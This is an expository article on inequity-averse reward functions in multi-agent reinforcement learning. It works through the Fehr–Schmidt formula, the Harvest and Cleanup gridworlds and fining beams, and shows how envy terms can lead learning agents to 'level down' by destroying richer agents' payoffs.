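# Leveling down: when inequity-averse rewards are satisfied by cutting other agents' payoffs

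## What is an inequity-averse reward, and what is leveling down?

An inequity-averse reward is a training signal equal to a learning agent's own payoff minus a penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. The formula comes from economics. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) used it to describe people who will give up money to make an outcome more equal. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted it for agents that learn by trial and error, with the aim of getting them to cooperate where selfish agents do not.

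Suppose two agents have payoffs of 4 and 10, and the second then loses 6. Both now have 4, and neither has gained anything. Yet the first agent's inequity-averse reward goes up because it is no longer behind. If one of its own actions caused the loss, training will tend to make that action more frequent.

This is called leveling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody's material payoff rises. The term comes from the philosophy of equality, where Derek Parfit used the name "Levelling Down Objection" for the complaint that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must see something good in such a loss. If the second agent instead transfers 3 units to the first, both end on 7, and the gap closes just as completely without destroying any payoff.

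### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

Fehr and Schmidt wanted one simple model for some awkward laboratory evidence. People press their advantage in competitive markets but share fairly evenly when two of them bargain, and many will pay to punish free riders. The proposed explanation is that some people compare their payoffs with those of the other players. For N players with payoffs x₁ to x_N, the utility of player i is

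Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over every other player j, and α and β may differ from player to player. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of player i, and α sets the price of each unit. This is the envy term. The second sum adds up how far player i is ahead of others, at a price of β, and this is the guilt term. In the papers the envy term goes by "disadvantageous inequity aversion" and the guilt term by "advantageous inequity aversion". The everyday names are only labels for two subtractions, and using them implies nothing about what an agent feels.

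The maximum with zero makes each gap count in only one term, envy or guilt. If a player has 6 and its two opponents have 4 and 10, the envy sum is 10 − 6 = 4, because the poorer opponent adds max(4 − 6, 0) = 0. The guilt sum is 6 − 4 = 2. Without the maximum, the envy sum would be 4 − 2 = 2, so the player's lead over one opponent would partly cancel its deficit against the other. A player ahead of everyone would have a negative envy penalty, which would reward it for being ahead.

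Dividing by N − 1 turns each sum into an average. The player with 6 has two opponents, so the envy penalty is 4α/2 = 2α and the guilt penalty is 2β/2 = β. Fehr and Schmidt included the division so that a larger group would not by itself make inequality weigh more heavily relative to a player's own payoff. As a result, in a group of five, cutting a single richer agent's payoff by one unit reduces a poorer agent's envy penalty by only a quarter as much as it would in a pair. The formula is also self-centered, so the player with 6 receives no penalty for the gap of 6 between the two opponents.

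Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the weight β is at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than the weight α. They kept β from exceeding α because they believed people mind being behind more than being ahead. They kept β below 1 because, in a two-player game, someone who is ahead with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead, which they thought very implausible. With β = 0.5, that player would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. They put no upper limit on α, and took behavior in bargaining and public-goods experiments as a sign that some people have values as high as 4.

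In the opening example N is 2 and the poorer agent's guilt term is zero, so its utility before the loss is

4 − α × (10 − 4) = 4 − 6α

and after the loss it is simply 4. The gain is 6α, which is positive for any α above zero. With α = 1 the utility climbs from −2 to 4. With α = 5, the setting that went with the strongest results in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, it climbs from −26 to 4. The richer agent's utility meanwhile goes from 10 − 6β to 4, a fall for every β below 1.

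An even split at 7 each would have given the poorer agent a utility of 7, so the formula ranks sharing above destruction. The problem arises when the poorer agent cannot bring about sharing but can reduce the other agent's payoff.

### Agents that learn side by side

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to collect more reward in the long run. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1.

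Several agents can learn independently in a shared environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents that each treated the others as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the others were learning. This keeps training tractable, but each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their behavior.

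Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, for example one point for an apple. Intrinsic reward is added by the designer to shape what the agent learns. In an inequity-averse reward, the agent's own payoff is extrinsic and the envy and guilt terms are intrinsic. The agent learns from the total, but researchers measure the group's success by the collective return, which is the sum of everyone's extrinsic rewards, including fines. Leveling down can therefore raise an agent's total reward while lowering the collective return.

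Designers add intrinsic rewards because selfish learners do badly in social dilemmas. The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

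In that game a player cooperates or defects with a single move. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that in real life cooperation is a property of a whole course of behavior and comes in degrees. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game over many steps in which some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and in which the long-run payoffs of playing these policies against each other form a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or fear (defecting pays more than being exploited). *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially this definition. Hughes and colleagues had extended it to any number of players by comparing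 what a player would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the other players.

### Harvest, Cleanup and the two beams

Most experiments on inequity-averse agents use two gridworlds, which are simple video games on a square grid. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Hughes and colleagues put five agents in each game and let each agent see a 15-by-15 window around itself.

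Harvest comes from the "commons game" of Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grow back only near other apples. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot with three or more apples within two squares of it has a 5% chance of growing a new one on each step. The chance is 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If an agent strips a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Picking fast benefits the individual, but the more agents pick in one place, the more likely they are to finish off the patch for everybody, so cooperating in Harvest means holding back.

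In Cleanup, agents have to work rather than show restraint. Apples grow in a field, while a river elsewhere on the map steadily fills with waste. The more waste there is, the more slowly new apples grow, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that level, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from picking apples. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five do that, no apples grow and none of them earns any reward.

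Hughes and colleagues tested whether these games are dilemmas by controlling which agents cooperated and which defected. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then compared the returns of cooperators and defectors and found the pattern of a dilemma in both games.

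Agents can also shoot at each other, and here the difference between two kinds of beam matters a good deal:

- The time-out beam, from Perolat and colleagues, removes the target from play for 25 steps. Neither side gains or loses any reward from the hit itself. The target misses the apples it could have eaten, and the shooter loses some time chasing and aiming.
- The fining beam, from Hughes and colleagues, takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's. A shot that misses is free.

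One successful fine thus removes 51 from the collective return, as much as 51 apples would add, and nobody receives any of it. Perolat and colleagues preferred the time-out because it acts within the game, whereas the fines that participants could pay to impose in earlier experiments with people changed only the scores.

Neither beam creates apples, but a hit can affect how many grow later. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues found that selfish agents learned to shoot each other more and more, and that the apple stock recovered as they did so because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When they switched the beam off, the agents learned much less sustainable behavior. A shot that seems only destructive may therefore leave some agent with more to eat a few hundred steps later, in which case it is not leveling down in the strict sense. A fine leaves its target in play, so it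 can help the apples recover only by changing what the target does next. To tell whether a hit levels down, one has to track payoffs as well as count shots.

### The version for games over time

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, which agents in Harvest don't have until the episode ends. Comparing rewards step by step would not work. On most steps an agent eats nothing, so an agent that has already eaten fifty apples and one that has eaten none would look equal. Two agents that take turns eating one apple would look unequal on every step, although they do equally well.

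Hughes and colleagues got around this by giving each agent a smoothed reward, a running sum in which older rewards fade:

e(t) = γ × λ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the extrinsic reward on step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number the designer picks to set how quickly past rewards fade from the sum. If γλ is 0.9, for example, an apple adds 1 to the sum when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after. The two agents that take turns will settle at sums of about 5.3 and 4.7, swapping places on each step, so most but not all of the false inequality is gone.

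The inequity-averse reward of agent i on step t then has the same shape as before:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Equation 3 in the original paper by Hughes and colleagues contains a misprint, which also appears in the NeurIPS proceedings version. The guilt term has the other agent's smoothed reward on both sides of the subtraction, but the first should be the agent's own. Demir and colleagues print the term correctly, as do Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Mohamed and colleagues object that each agent needs to know everyone's rewards to compute the comparison. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe every smoothed reward, but that information is rarely available outside a simulation.

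Smoothing also changes the total penalty for a gap. The 1999 formula applies the penalty once, while the version for games over time applies it on every step for as long as the gap lasts. With γλ at 0.9, if an agent starts level with another and the other eats one apple, the first agent loses α/(N − 1) on that step, nine-tenths of that on the next, and about ten times the first amount in all if neither of them earns anything more. Ten steps after a hit, a fine of 50 still lowers the target's smoothed reward by about 17, so a single shot can shift the comparison between two agents for a long time.

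## When does harming a better-off agent raise an agent's own reward?

In the opening example, the poorer agent gave up nothing when the richer agent lost. In practice, an agent that harms another usually gives up some reward or time, so the harm raises its inequity-averse reward only if it gives up little enough. Hughes and colleagues describe the incentive to punish but don't calculate this limit, which follows from the Fehr–Schmidt formula in a few lines. The calculations below set the guilt weight β to zero, so only envy matters, and hold everyone's later behavior fixed.

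### The price at which harm pays

Suppose an agent is behind m of the N − 1 others and more than c ahead of the rest. It can give up c of its own payoff to cut the payoff of one agent ahead of it by d, and that agent stays ahead after the loss.

The attacker's own payoff falls by c. The target's lead shrinks by d, but the attacker has also become poorer, which widens the lead of all m agents by c each. The leads therefore shrink by d − mc in total, and the attacker's utility changes by

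−c + α(d − mc)/(N − 1)

This is positive when

α > (N − 1)c/(d − mc)

provided that d is larger than mc. If it isn't, no envy weight is high enough, because the attacker falls behind the whole group at least as fast as it drags one member down.

With five agents and the fining beam, N is 5, c is 1 and d is 50. The threshold is 4/49, or about 0.08, if one agent is ahead, and 4/46, or about 0.09, if all four others are. The weight of 5 that Hughes and colleagues used is roughly sixty times as high. Mohamed and colleagues put seven agents in Harvest with the same beam, which raises the threshold only to between 0.12 and 0.14. They also note that an agent averse to being behind has a reason to fire at one that is ahead.

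The same condition can be written as a minimum amount of damage per unit of cost:

d/c > m + (N − 1)/α

For two players this becomes (1 + α)/α, which is the figure Fehr and Schmidt give. In their example, a player with α = 4 will give up a dollar if doing so costs a richer opponent at least $1.25. The same player in a group of five would want $2 of damage for its dollar if one person were ahead, and $5 if all four were. Larger groups thus make harm less attractive, partly because the formula averages envy over more people and partly because the attacker loses ground to everyone it does not hit. The fining beam does $50 of damage for a dollar, so neither effect comes close to stopping it. (Rejecting a low offer in bargaining is a trade of the same kind, at a price set by the offer.)

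When an agent fires the time-out beam, the apples it gives up and the apples its target misses both depend on how many each would otherwise have eaten. Take five agents with α = 5. If only the target is ahead of the shooter, the target must miss at least 1.8 apples for each apple the shooter gives up, or the shot lowers the shooter's own reward. A target that eats one apple every ten steps will miss about 2.5 during a time-out, so giving up one apple to fire raises the shooter's reward. If all four other agents are ahead, the threshold rises to 4.8 apples, and the same shot lowers the shooter's reward.

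### Fining compared with eating

An agent trained to maximize reward will not necessarily attack whenever doing so would raise its reward, because another action, such as eating, may raise it more.

When m of the N agents are ahead of an agent, collecting one apple raises its payoff by 1 and cuts each of their leads by 1, so its reward rises by 1 + αm/(N − 1), where α is the envy weight. Destroying one unit of a richer agent's payoff raises its reward by only α/(N − 1), even if it loses no payoff by doing so. Collecting an apple therefore raises the reward more than destroying a unit at every envy weight. With five agents, α = 5 and one agent ahead, the increases are 2.25 and 1.25.

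An agent in these games chooses between an apple that raises its own payoff by 1 and a shot that lowers another agent's payoff by 50, rather than between one-unit changes to each payoff.

Not all of that 50 counts, however. Once the target has dropped level with the shooter, further damage does nothing to reduce envy. (A positive β would charge the shooter for ending up ahead, and a negative β would pay it.) Suppose the target leads by g, which is less than 49, and every other agent is at least one apple behind the shooter, so that paying for the shot does not put the shooter behind anyone new. With α = 5, the fine removes an envy penalty of 1.25g and costs 1, for a net gain of

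1.25g − 1

Eating an apple raises the agent's reward by 2.25 as long as the target is at least one apple ahead. Fining the target raises the agent's reward once the lead exceeds 0.8 apples, and raises it more than eating an apple does once the lead exceeds 2.6. At a lead of 10, one fine adds 11.5, about as much as eating five apples.

The more agents an agent is behind, the better eating becomes relative to fining, because an apple narrows every gap and a fine narrows only one. If all four others are ahead, an apple is worth 6, and a fine is better only if its target leads by more than 8.6.

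Those comparisons assume that there is an apple to eat, but there may be none in a stripped Harvest or beside a dirty river in Cleanup. If an agent has nothing to eat, the lead of 0.8 is enough for it to gain from shooting. In Harvest, the envy term therefore favors attacks most strongly when apples are depleted, which is also when the group has least to lose from fighting over them, although the fines still reduce the collective return.

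Earning can also be harder for some agents than for others. Demir and colleagues warn that agents with lower rewards may defect just to narrow the gap. One of their versions of Harvest has ten agents and a time-out beam, and an apple is worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. Their envy weight in Harvest is 3. For a low-reward agent that is behind all five high-reward agents, the Fehr–Schmidt formula makes earning one unit worth as much as destroying 5 + 9/3 = 8 units of their reward. If every apple were worth 1, the agent would have to deny a rival eight apples to match eating one. With the unequal rewards, eating an apple brings it only 0.5 and each apple denied lowers the rival's reward by 1.5, so denying three apples is enough, even if no one has exploited the agent.

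Fines create the largest gaps. Suppose five agents are level and one fines another. The victim is now at −50, the shooter at −1 and the three bystanders at 0. If α is 5, the victim gains 56.5 by fining either the shooter or a bystander, since either shot reduces the sum of the gaps by 46. Eating an apple gains it 6. Fining the shooter looks like retaliation, but the formula doesn't take into account who fired first. One stray shot can therefore give its victim a strong incentive to fine somebody, and the next victim will then be in the same position.

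### What smoothing adds

The analysis so far has counted each payoff once. Smoothed rewards penalize an agent repeatedly for the same gap, and in the earlier example with γλ at 0.9, the total is about ten times the original penalty. That figure ignores the learner's discounting of later penalties. Hughes and colleagues do not report the full effect, but it can be calculated from the definition.

If an agent's reward changes by 1, then k steps later its smoothed reward still differs by γλ to the power k, and the learner discounts a penalty that far away by γ to the power k. As long as the order of the two agents does not change, the whole series adds up to

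1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + … = 1/(1 − γ²λ)

This is the multiplier on the envy term. The agent's own apple, or the 1 it loses by issuing a fine, counts only once in its extrinsic reward. Smoothing therefore acts like raising the envy weight from α to α times the multiplier.

How much higher depends on settings that papers do not always report. Hughes and colleagues state neither γ nor λ. Demir and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which gives a multiplier of about 8.5. Raising λ to 0.975 would make it about 22.5. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), who evolved the social part of the reward in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, also used 0.975, but as the entire decay per step, without multiplying it by γ. With their discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.975), or about 28.8. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), the inequity-averse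 agents in Cleanup had λ = 0.95 and an envy weight of zero, so smoothing could magnify only their guilt.

The table applies these multipliers to the example of five agents with a fining beam, in which only the target is ahead of the shooter. It assumes nobody earns anything after the choice, so the gaps fade.

| Smoothing, with γ = 0.99 | Multiplier | Envy weight above which a fine pays, if the target leads by 3 | Lead above which a fine beats an apple, if α = 5 |
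|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.33 | 2.6 |
| λ = 0.9, as in Demir and colleagues | 8.5 | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| λ = 0.975 | 22.5 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| Whole decay 0.975, as in Wang and colleagues | 28.8 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

Eating an apple still raises an agent's reward more than destroying one of a better-off agent's apples, but only slightly when just one agent is ahead. With α = 5 and a smoothing multiplier of 22.5, eating one apple raises the reward as much as destroying 1.04 apples, compared with 1.8 before smoothing. The difference is small because the apple's direct value of 1 is now tiny relative to its effect on the inequity penalty.

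The envy weights in these experiments are therefore also hard to compare with those economists estimate for people, such as Fehr and Schmidt's top value of 4. A learning agent with α = 3 and a multiplier of 8.5 trades its own reward against a rival's lead as if its weight in the one-shot formula were about 25.

Smoothing also limits how large a lead can grow from apples, because past rewards decay. An agent that ate an apple on every step would settle at a smoothed reward of about 9 with λ = 0.9, or about 29 with λ = 0.975, so apples alone never create the lead of 49 at which a fine's full damage counts. An agent falls that far behind only if another agent has fined it, so the small-gap comparison is the relevant one until the first fine.

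When agents keep eating, the shooter does benefit from a fine's excess damage. Suppose the target eats faster and would otherwise keep a steady lead of 3. A fine puts it behind the shooter for about 24 steps with λ = 0.9, or 79 steps with λ = 0.975, and during that time the shooter incurs no envy penalty for it. Then the target moves ahead again, the penalty returns, and another shot becomes attractive. The simple multiplier does not cover this case, because the order of the two agents changes twice.

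### Fehr and Schmidt's condition for punishment

Fehr and Schmidt had already derived a condition of this kind in 1999, for a public-goods game with punishment. Each of *n* players starts with the same sum and decides how much to contribute to a common project. Each unit contributed pays every player *a*, where 1/*n* < *a* < 1, so the contributor loses money on it while the group gains. In a second stage, the players see what everyone gave, and each can pay *c*, which is less than 1, to reduce another player's payoff by one unit.

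Selfish players would never pay to punish. Knowing this, nobody would fear punishment, and nobody would contribute. Fehr and Schmidt argued that a single inequity-averse player can be enough to change the outcome, even if all the rest are selfish. This player, whom they call a conditionally cooperative enforcer, needs enough guilt to contribute when the others do (a + β must be at least 1), and enough envy to carry out the threat:

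c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α)]

Rearranging gives the threshold derived above with d = 1 and m = N − 1. The lone enforcer counts as behind everyone else. It trails the defector until the last unit of punishment, and it trails the other contributors because punishing lowers its payoff but not theirs.

In their example with four players and c = 0.2, the enforcer needs an α of at least 1.5. If punishment cost a third of a unit or more, no α would do. Several enforcers make it easier. With n′ of them, the condition becomes

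c < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

For β = 0.6, two enforcers each need an α of only about 0.8, because an enforcer who leaves enforcement to a partner ends up ahead of that partner and incurs a guilt penalty. Each enforcer also falls behind fewer agents, since fewer contributors stay idle.

Fehr and Schmidt then asked how often a group would contain such people. Based on bargaining experiments, they had assumed that 10% of people have an α of 4 and another 30% an α of 1, all with a β of 0.6. On those assumptions, 61% of randomly drawn groups of four can sustain full cooperation. In the experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that they wanted to explain, about 80% of the participants contributed everything in the final period. Fehr and Schmidt called the match rough. They had also simplified by assuming that envy and guilt are perfectly correlated.

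An enforcer loses 0.02 per unit of damage with the fining beam, a tenth of the 0.2 it loses with punishment in that example. A lone enforcer in a group of four would need an α of only 0.06. But Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers can choose exactly how much to take, and the equilibrium punishment leaves the defector with the same payoff as them, while the beam removes 50 at a time, however small the offense.

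A more important difference is that in Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium nobody gets punished. Everyone contributes because the threat of punishment is credible, and it is credible because the enforcer would raise its own utility by destroying some of a defector's payoff. The willingness to level down thus protects the common project, and no payoff is destroyed as long as no one defects. Agents that learn by trial and error can't foresee the punishment at the start, and can discover that defecting brings fines only after some agent has imposed them.

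In the equilibrium, when a single selfish player defects, enforcers punish only that player. The published proof checks that an enforcer would not gain by punishing the defector less, but not whether it would gain by also punishing others. Suppose that after the first stage a defector has 18 and three contributors have 10 each. One contributor is an enforcer with α = 4, and punishment costs 0.2 per unit. Under Fehr and Schmidt's strategy, the enforcer pays 2 to take 10 from the defector. Both end on 8, the other two contributors keep their 10, and the enforcer's utility rises from −0.67 to 2.67.

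But the enforcer is now 2 behind two contributors who did nothing wrong. If it pays another 0.2 to take 1 from one of them, its utility rises again, to 3. It keeps gaining by taking more until all four players have 6, at which point its utility is also 6 and half of the original 48 units are gone. Defection is still deterred, since the defector would have had more than 10 by contributing, but the two contributors each lose 4 because they were ahead of the enforcer.

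Hughes and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the fines fall mainly on defectors, when they argue that envy can support cooperation among learning agents. They suggest two reasons this might happen. In Harvest, keeping away from an agent that fires may mean leaving apples alone, and agents that fire may not hit each other, to avoid retaliation. Both reasons depend on the game and on what the other agents have learned. The envy term itself gives an agent the same reward for cutting the payoff of a careful harvester with a lead of 5 as for cutting that of a reckless one with the same lead.

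## Did aversion to being behind drive punishment in the first experiments?

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiments that put an envy term into games played over many steps, using Harvest and Cleanup. They gave agents an envy weight about sixty times the level at which using the fining beam becomes worthwhile. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, they concluded that envious agents police a commons by fining defectors. (That title is from an early version, and the published title uses the weaker phrase "improves cooperation".) There is good evidence that envy produced punishment, but much weaker evidence that agents aimed it at over-harvesting.

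Each of the five agents learned independently with A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor chooses actions. After an action at step t, the algorithm compares what happened over the next k steps with the prediction:

A = u(t) + γu(t + 1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹u(t + k − 1) + γᵏV(t + k) − V(t)

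Here u is the agent's total reward, extrinsic and intrinsic together, and V is the critic's prediction. A positive A makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative A makes it less likely. For each agent, 24 copies played in separate games at once and pooled what they learned.

When a shot reduces the envy penalty for the next few steps, the agent receives more reward than the critic predicted. The advantage A is then positive, so the agent learns to shoot more often.

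The selfish baseline was the same learner without the intrinsic terms. Hughes and colleagues swept over the weights and got their best results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Smoothing magnifies the effect of the small guilt weight. If γ were 0.99 and λ 0.975, for example, an agent ahead of all four others would lose about 0.05 × 22.5 = 1.1 in guilt for each apple it ate, slightly more than the apple is worth.

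### More apples in Harvest, and heavy fines

Hughes and colleagues tracked three measures in Harvest: collective return, the number of apples eaten, and sustainability, which is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. That average is later if agents leave apples to regrow and earlier if they strip the map. All three measures improved a little over the selfish baseline when all five agents were guilt-averse. They improved much more when agents were envious, even if only one of the five was.

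The groups with one envious agent are the most informative, because the other four agents had ordinary selfish rewards. If anything, the envy term should make an agent eat more greedily, since one that is behind all four others gains 6 from an apple instead of 1. The improvement must therefore have come from what the envious agent did to the others, or from what it did instead of eating.

Hughes and colleagues favor the first explanation, that a single envious agent fines defectors and they learn to hold back. But an agent that is chasing and firing isn't picking apples, and Perolat and colleagues had already found that the apple stock recovers when fewer agents pick at once. The three measures describe the whole group, so they cannot separate deterrence from the absence of one picker. A group of four selfish agents and a fifth that never picks apples would have been a useful control. A NeurIPS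 reviewer of their paper suggested another missing comparison, the payoffs of each type of agent in mixed groups. This would show whether the lone punisher itself gains from punishing or loses reward while the others benefit.

The number of apples eaten and the collective return can differ widely for the same group, because fines reduce only the second:

collective return = apples eaten − 51 × successful fines

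One hit every 50 steps would cancel the reward from 1,020 apples in a 1,000-step episode. Fines don't affect the sustainability measure, which counts only the steps on which an agent's reward is positive. A group that harvests carefully can therefore score well on sustainability even if fines cancel most of its reward.

Hughes and colleagues plotted both quantities and acknowledged that envy produces cooperation in Harvest in a "grossly inefficient manner", with "huge amounts of collective resource" lost to fines. Taken at face value, their summary still puts the envious groups ahead of the selfish ones on collective return. If so, the envious groups must have eaten more than 51 extra apples for each extra hit.

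If punishment works as a deterrent, heavy fines are puzzling, because in Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium the threat alone is enough. The envy term may explain them. Apples regrow at random, so some agent is nearly always ahead, and even a small lead can make fining the leader worthwhile, however carefully it harvests. An agent can be sure of avoiding fines only if it has no lead, which it can't guarantee while it is eating.

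Hughes and colleagues point out that people in laboratory games also lose a great deal to punishment. The size of the loss among learning agents seems to depend on the setting. Mohamed and colleagues reran the same kind of learner with seven agents in 2026 and got a mean collective return of −1,935 in Harvest.

### Why guilt worked in Cleanup and envy did not

In Cleanup, the results were reversed. In groups of five guilt-averse agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's collective return was high. Envy did not improve on the selfish baseline.

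The river needs steady cleaning because new waste has a 50% chance of appearing on each step, until waste covers 40% of the river. Keeping the river from getting dirtier means removing about 500 pieces of waste per episode, or about 250 for each of two cleaners.

Guilt can get agents to do this work once one of them has cleaned by accident. Apples grow, the agents in the field eat them, and those agents are now ahead of the cleaner. If an eater leads each of k cleaners by g, its guilt penalty on that step is

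β × k × g/4

In Cleanup, an agent's guilt penalty grows when it eats more apples and shrinks when it cleans, because cleaning lets apples grow for others to eat. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents will quickly learn by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to escape the penalty. They call guilt an "unambiguous feedback signal" in this game, which is too strong, because an agent can also reduce its lead by no longer eating. When Mohamed and colleagues used a strong guilt weight in Cleanup, their agents stopped eating.

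The penalty also explains why a single guilt-averse agent isn't enough. If nobody else cleans, k is zero and a guilt-averse agent in the field has no penalty to escape. If it goes to clean while four selfish agents eat, it is behind all of them, so its guilt penalty is again zero. Either way, it has the same incentives as a selfish agent. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt-averse agents must make up a large part of the group to succeed, whereas one envious agent was enough in Harvest. A referee of their paper raised a related concern, asking whether guilt makes an agent very exploitable when the designer doesn't control the others.

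Hughes and colleagues say envy fails in Cleanup because punishing a free rider does not make cleaning any more attractive. In Harvest, an agent driven away from the apples leaves them to regrow for that moment, which is what cooperation requires there. But an agent driven out of the field in Cleanup has only stopped eating, and it still has to find the river and discover that cleaning helps.

The formula suggests a further reason, which they do not discuss. Envy makes cleaning *less* attractive. Suppose five agents start level and one of them, with an envy weight of 5, cleans the river. Thanks to its work the other four each eat x apples, and the cleaner itself gets to eat y, which is fewer than x. Its utility is

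y − 5(x − y) = 6y − 5x

If the cleaner had not cleaned the river, no apples would have grown and its utility would have been zero. Cleaning gives it a higher utility than that only if it eats more than five-sixths as many apples as each of the others. If the others eat 12 each and the cleaner eats 9, it has more apples than it would with a dirty river, but its utility is −6. So an envious agent can level down in Cleanup by leaving the river dirty, without using the punishment beam.

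### Delaying the intrinsic reward

Hughes and colleagues also claimed that inequity aversion helps agents learn. In an intertemporal social dilemma, as they define it, defecting is the best choice in the short term, and the damage to the group comes later. Learning to connect the two is a problem known in reinforcement learning as temporal credit assignment, and it is hard because so much else happens in between. The companion paper *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) made this claim its main theme.

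Harvest shows how weak the signal is. An empty spot with one apple nearby takes 200 steps on average to grow another, and an agent that eats the nearby apple forfeits that growth. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 200 steps away is worth about 0.13 now, compared with 1 for the apple in front of the agent, even if the agent predicts the later apple perfectly and is sure to be the one that eats it.

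An inequity penalty arrives much sooner. An agent that eats faster than its neighbors pulls ahead within a few steps, and guilt starts to reduce its reward at once. Envy acts indirectly, through the other agents. When they fall behind, the envy penalty gives them a reason to fire at the greedy agent, which then loses 50 soon after eating. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system" that gets agents to act in the group's long-term interest even though they can't foresee long-term consequences.

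To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, so agents still received penalties for inequality, but not when it arose. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer raised the number of apples eaten in Harvest. The researchers inferred that effective policing emerges only if the envy penalty coincides with over-consumption.

This sensible experiment rules out the idea that the intrinsic rewards help just by being present, for instance as random noise that makes agents explore more. It doesn't establish the whole theory, though. An envious agent could fire at whoever is ahead simply because firing shrinks its penalty. With a delay, the old penalties would continue after the shot and the relief would arrive while the agent was doing something unrelated, so A3C would be unlikely to reinforce firing. The delay should thus abolish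 punishment even if the punishment had nothing to do with the future of the commons. Running the delay in a game without long-term consequences would have helped. If it removed the attacks there too, the result in Harvest would reflect how agents learn to shoot and would be weak evidence about how they learn restraint.

Hughes and colleagues report apples eaten, not collective return, for delayed envy in Harvest. Agents that no longer learn to punish also stop losing 51 in reward per hit, so the delay could have reduced collective return much less than the drop in apples suggests.

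### The Take apples game

The most revealing experiment for leveling down is a small one by Hughes and colleagues, although they included it to test whether their agents behave like people in the Dictator game. In that game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous recipient. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues built three similar gridworld games in which two agents collect apples in separate rooms and one agent has a button.

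| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left agent sends all its uneaten apples to the right room | Guilt-averse agents |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | The left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own | Guilt-averse agents |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | The right agent removes all uncollected apples from the left room | Envious agents |

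Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons, and Hughes and colleagues report that the selfish baseline behaved accordingly.

In Take apples, the right agent can press a button that destroys the left agent's apples. Suppose that without a press, the right agent ends with 10 apples and the left agent with 20. With an envy weight of 5, the right agent's utility is then 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. If the right agent presses the button at the start, it still ends with 10 apples but the left agent ends with none, so the right agent's utility is 10. Together they eat 10 apples instead of 30.

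The right agent could also wait until the left agent has eaten 10 apples and then press, which would remove only the excess and leave both with 10. But with the guilt weight at zero, its utility would again be 10, so under the Fehr–Schmidt formula a purely envious agent has no reason to let the left agent have those 10 apples. Smoothed rewards even favor pressing early, because the left agent might eat faster and be ahead for a while before the right agent presses. A positive guilt weight would make waiting worthwhile.

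An attack in Harvest could have several explanations other than leveling down, and Take apples removes nearly all of them. The left agent is ahead because of where it started, so it has broken no norm of restraint. The apples do not regrow, so there is no commons to protect. The left agent cannot share, so pressing the button can't teach it to. At most, it could learn to eat faster before the apples vanish. The envious agents still pressed the button, which fits the definition of leveling down.

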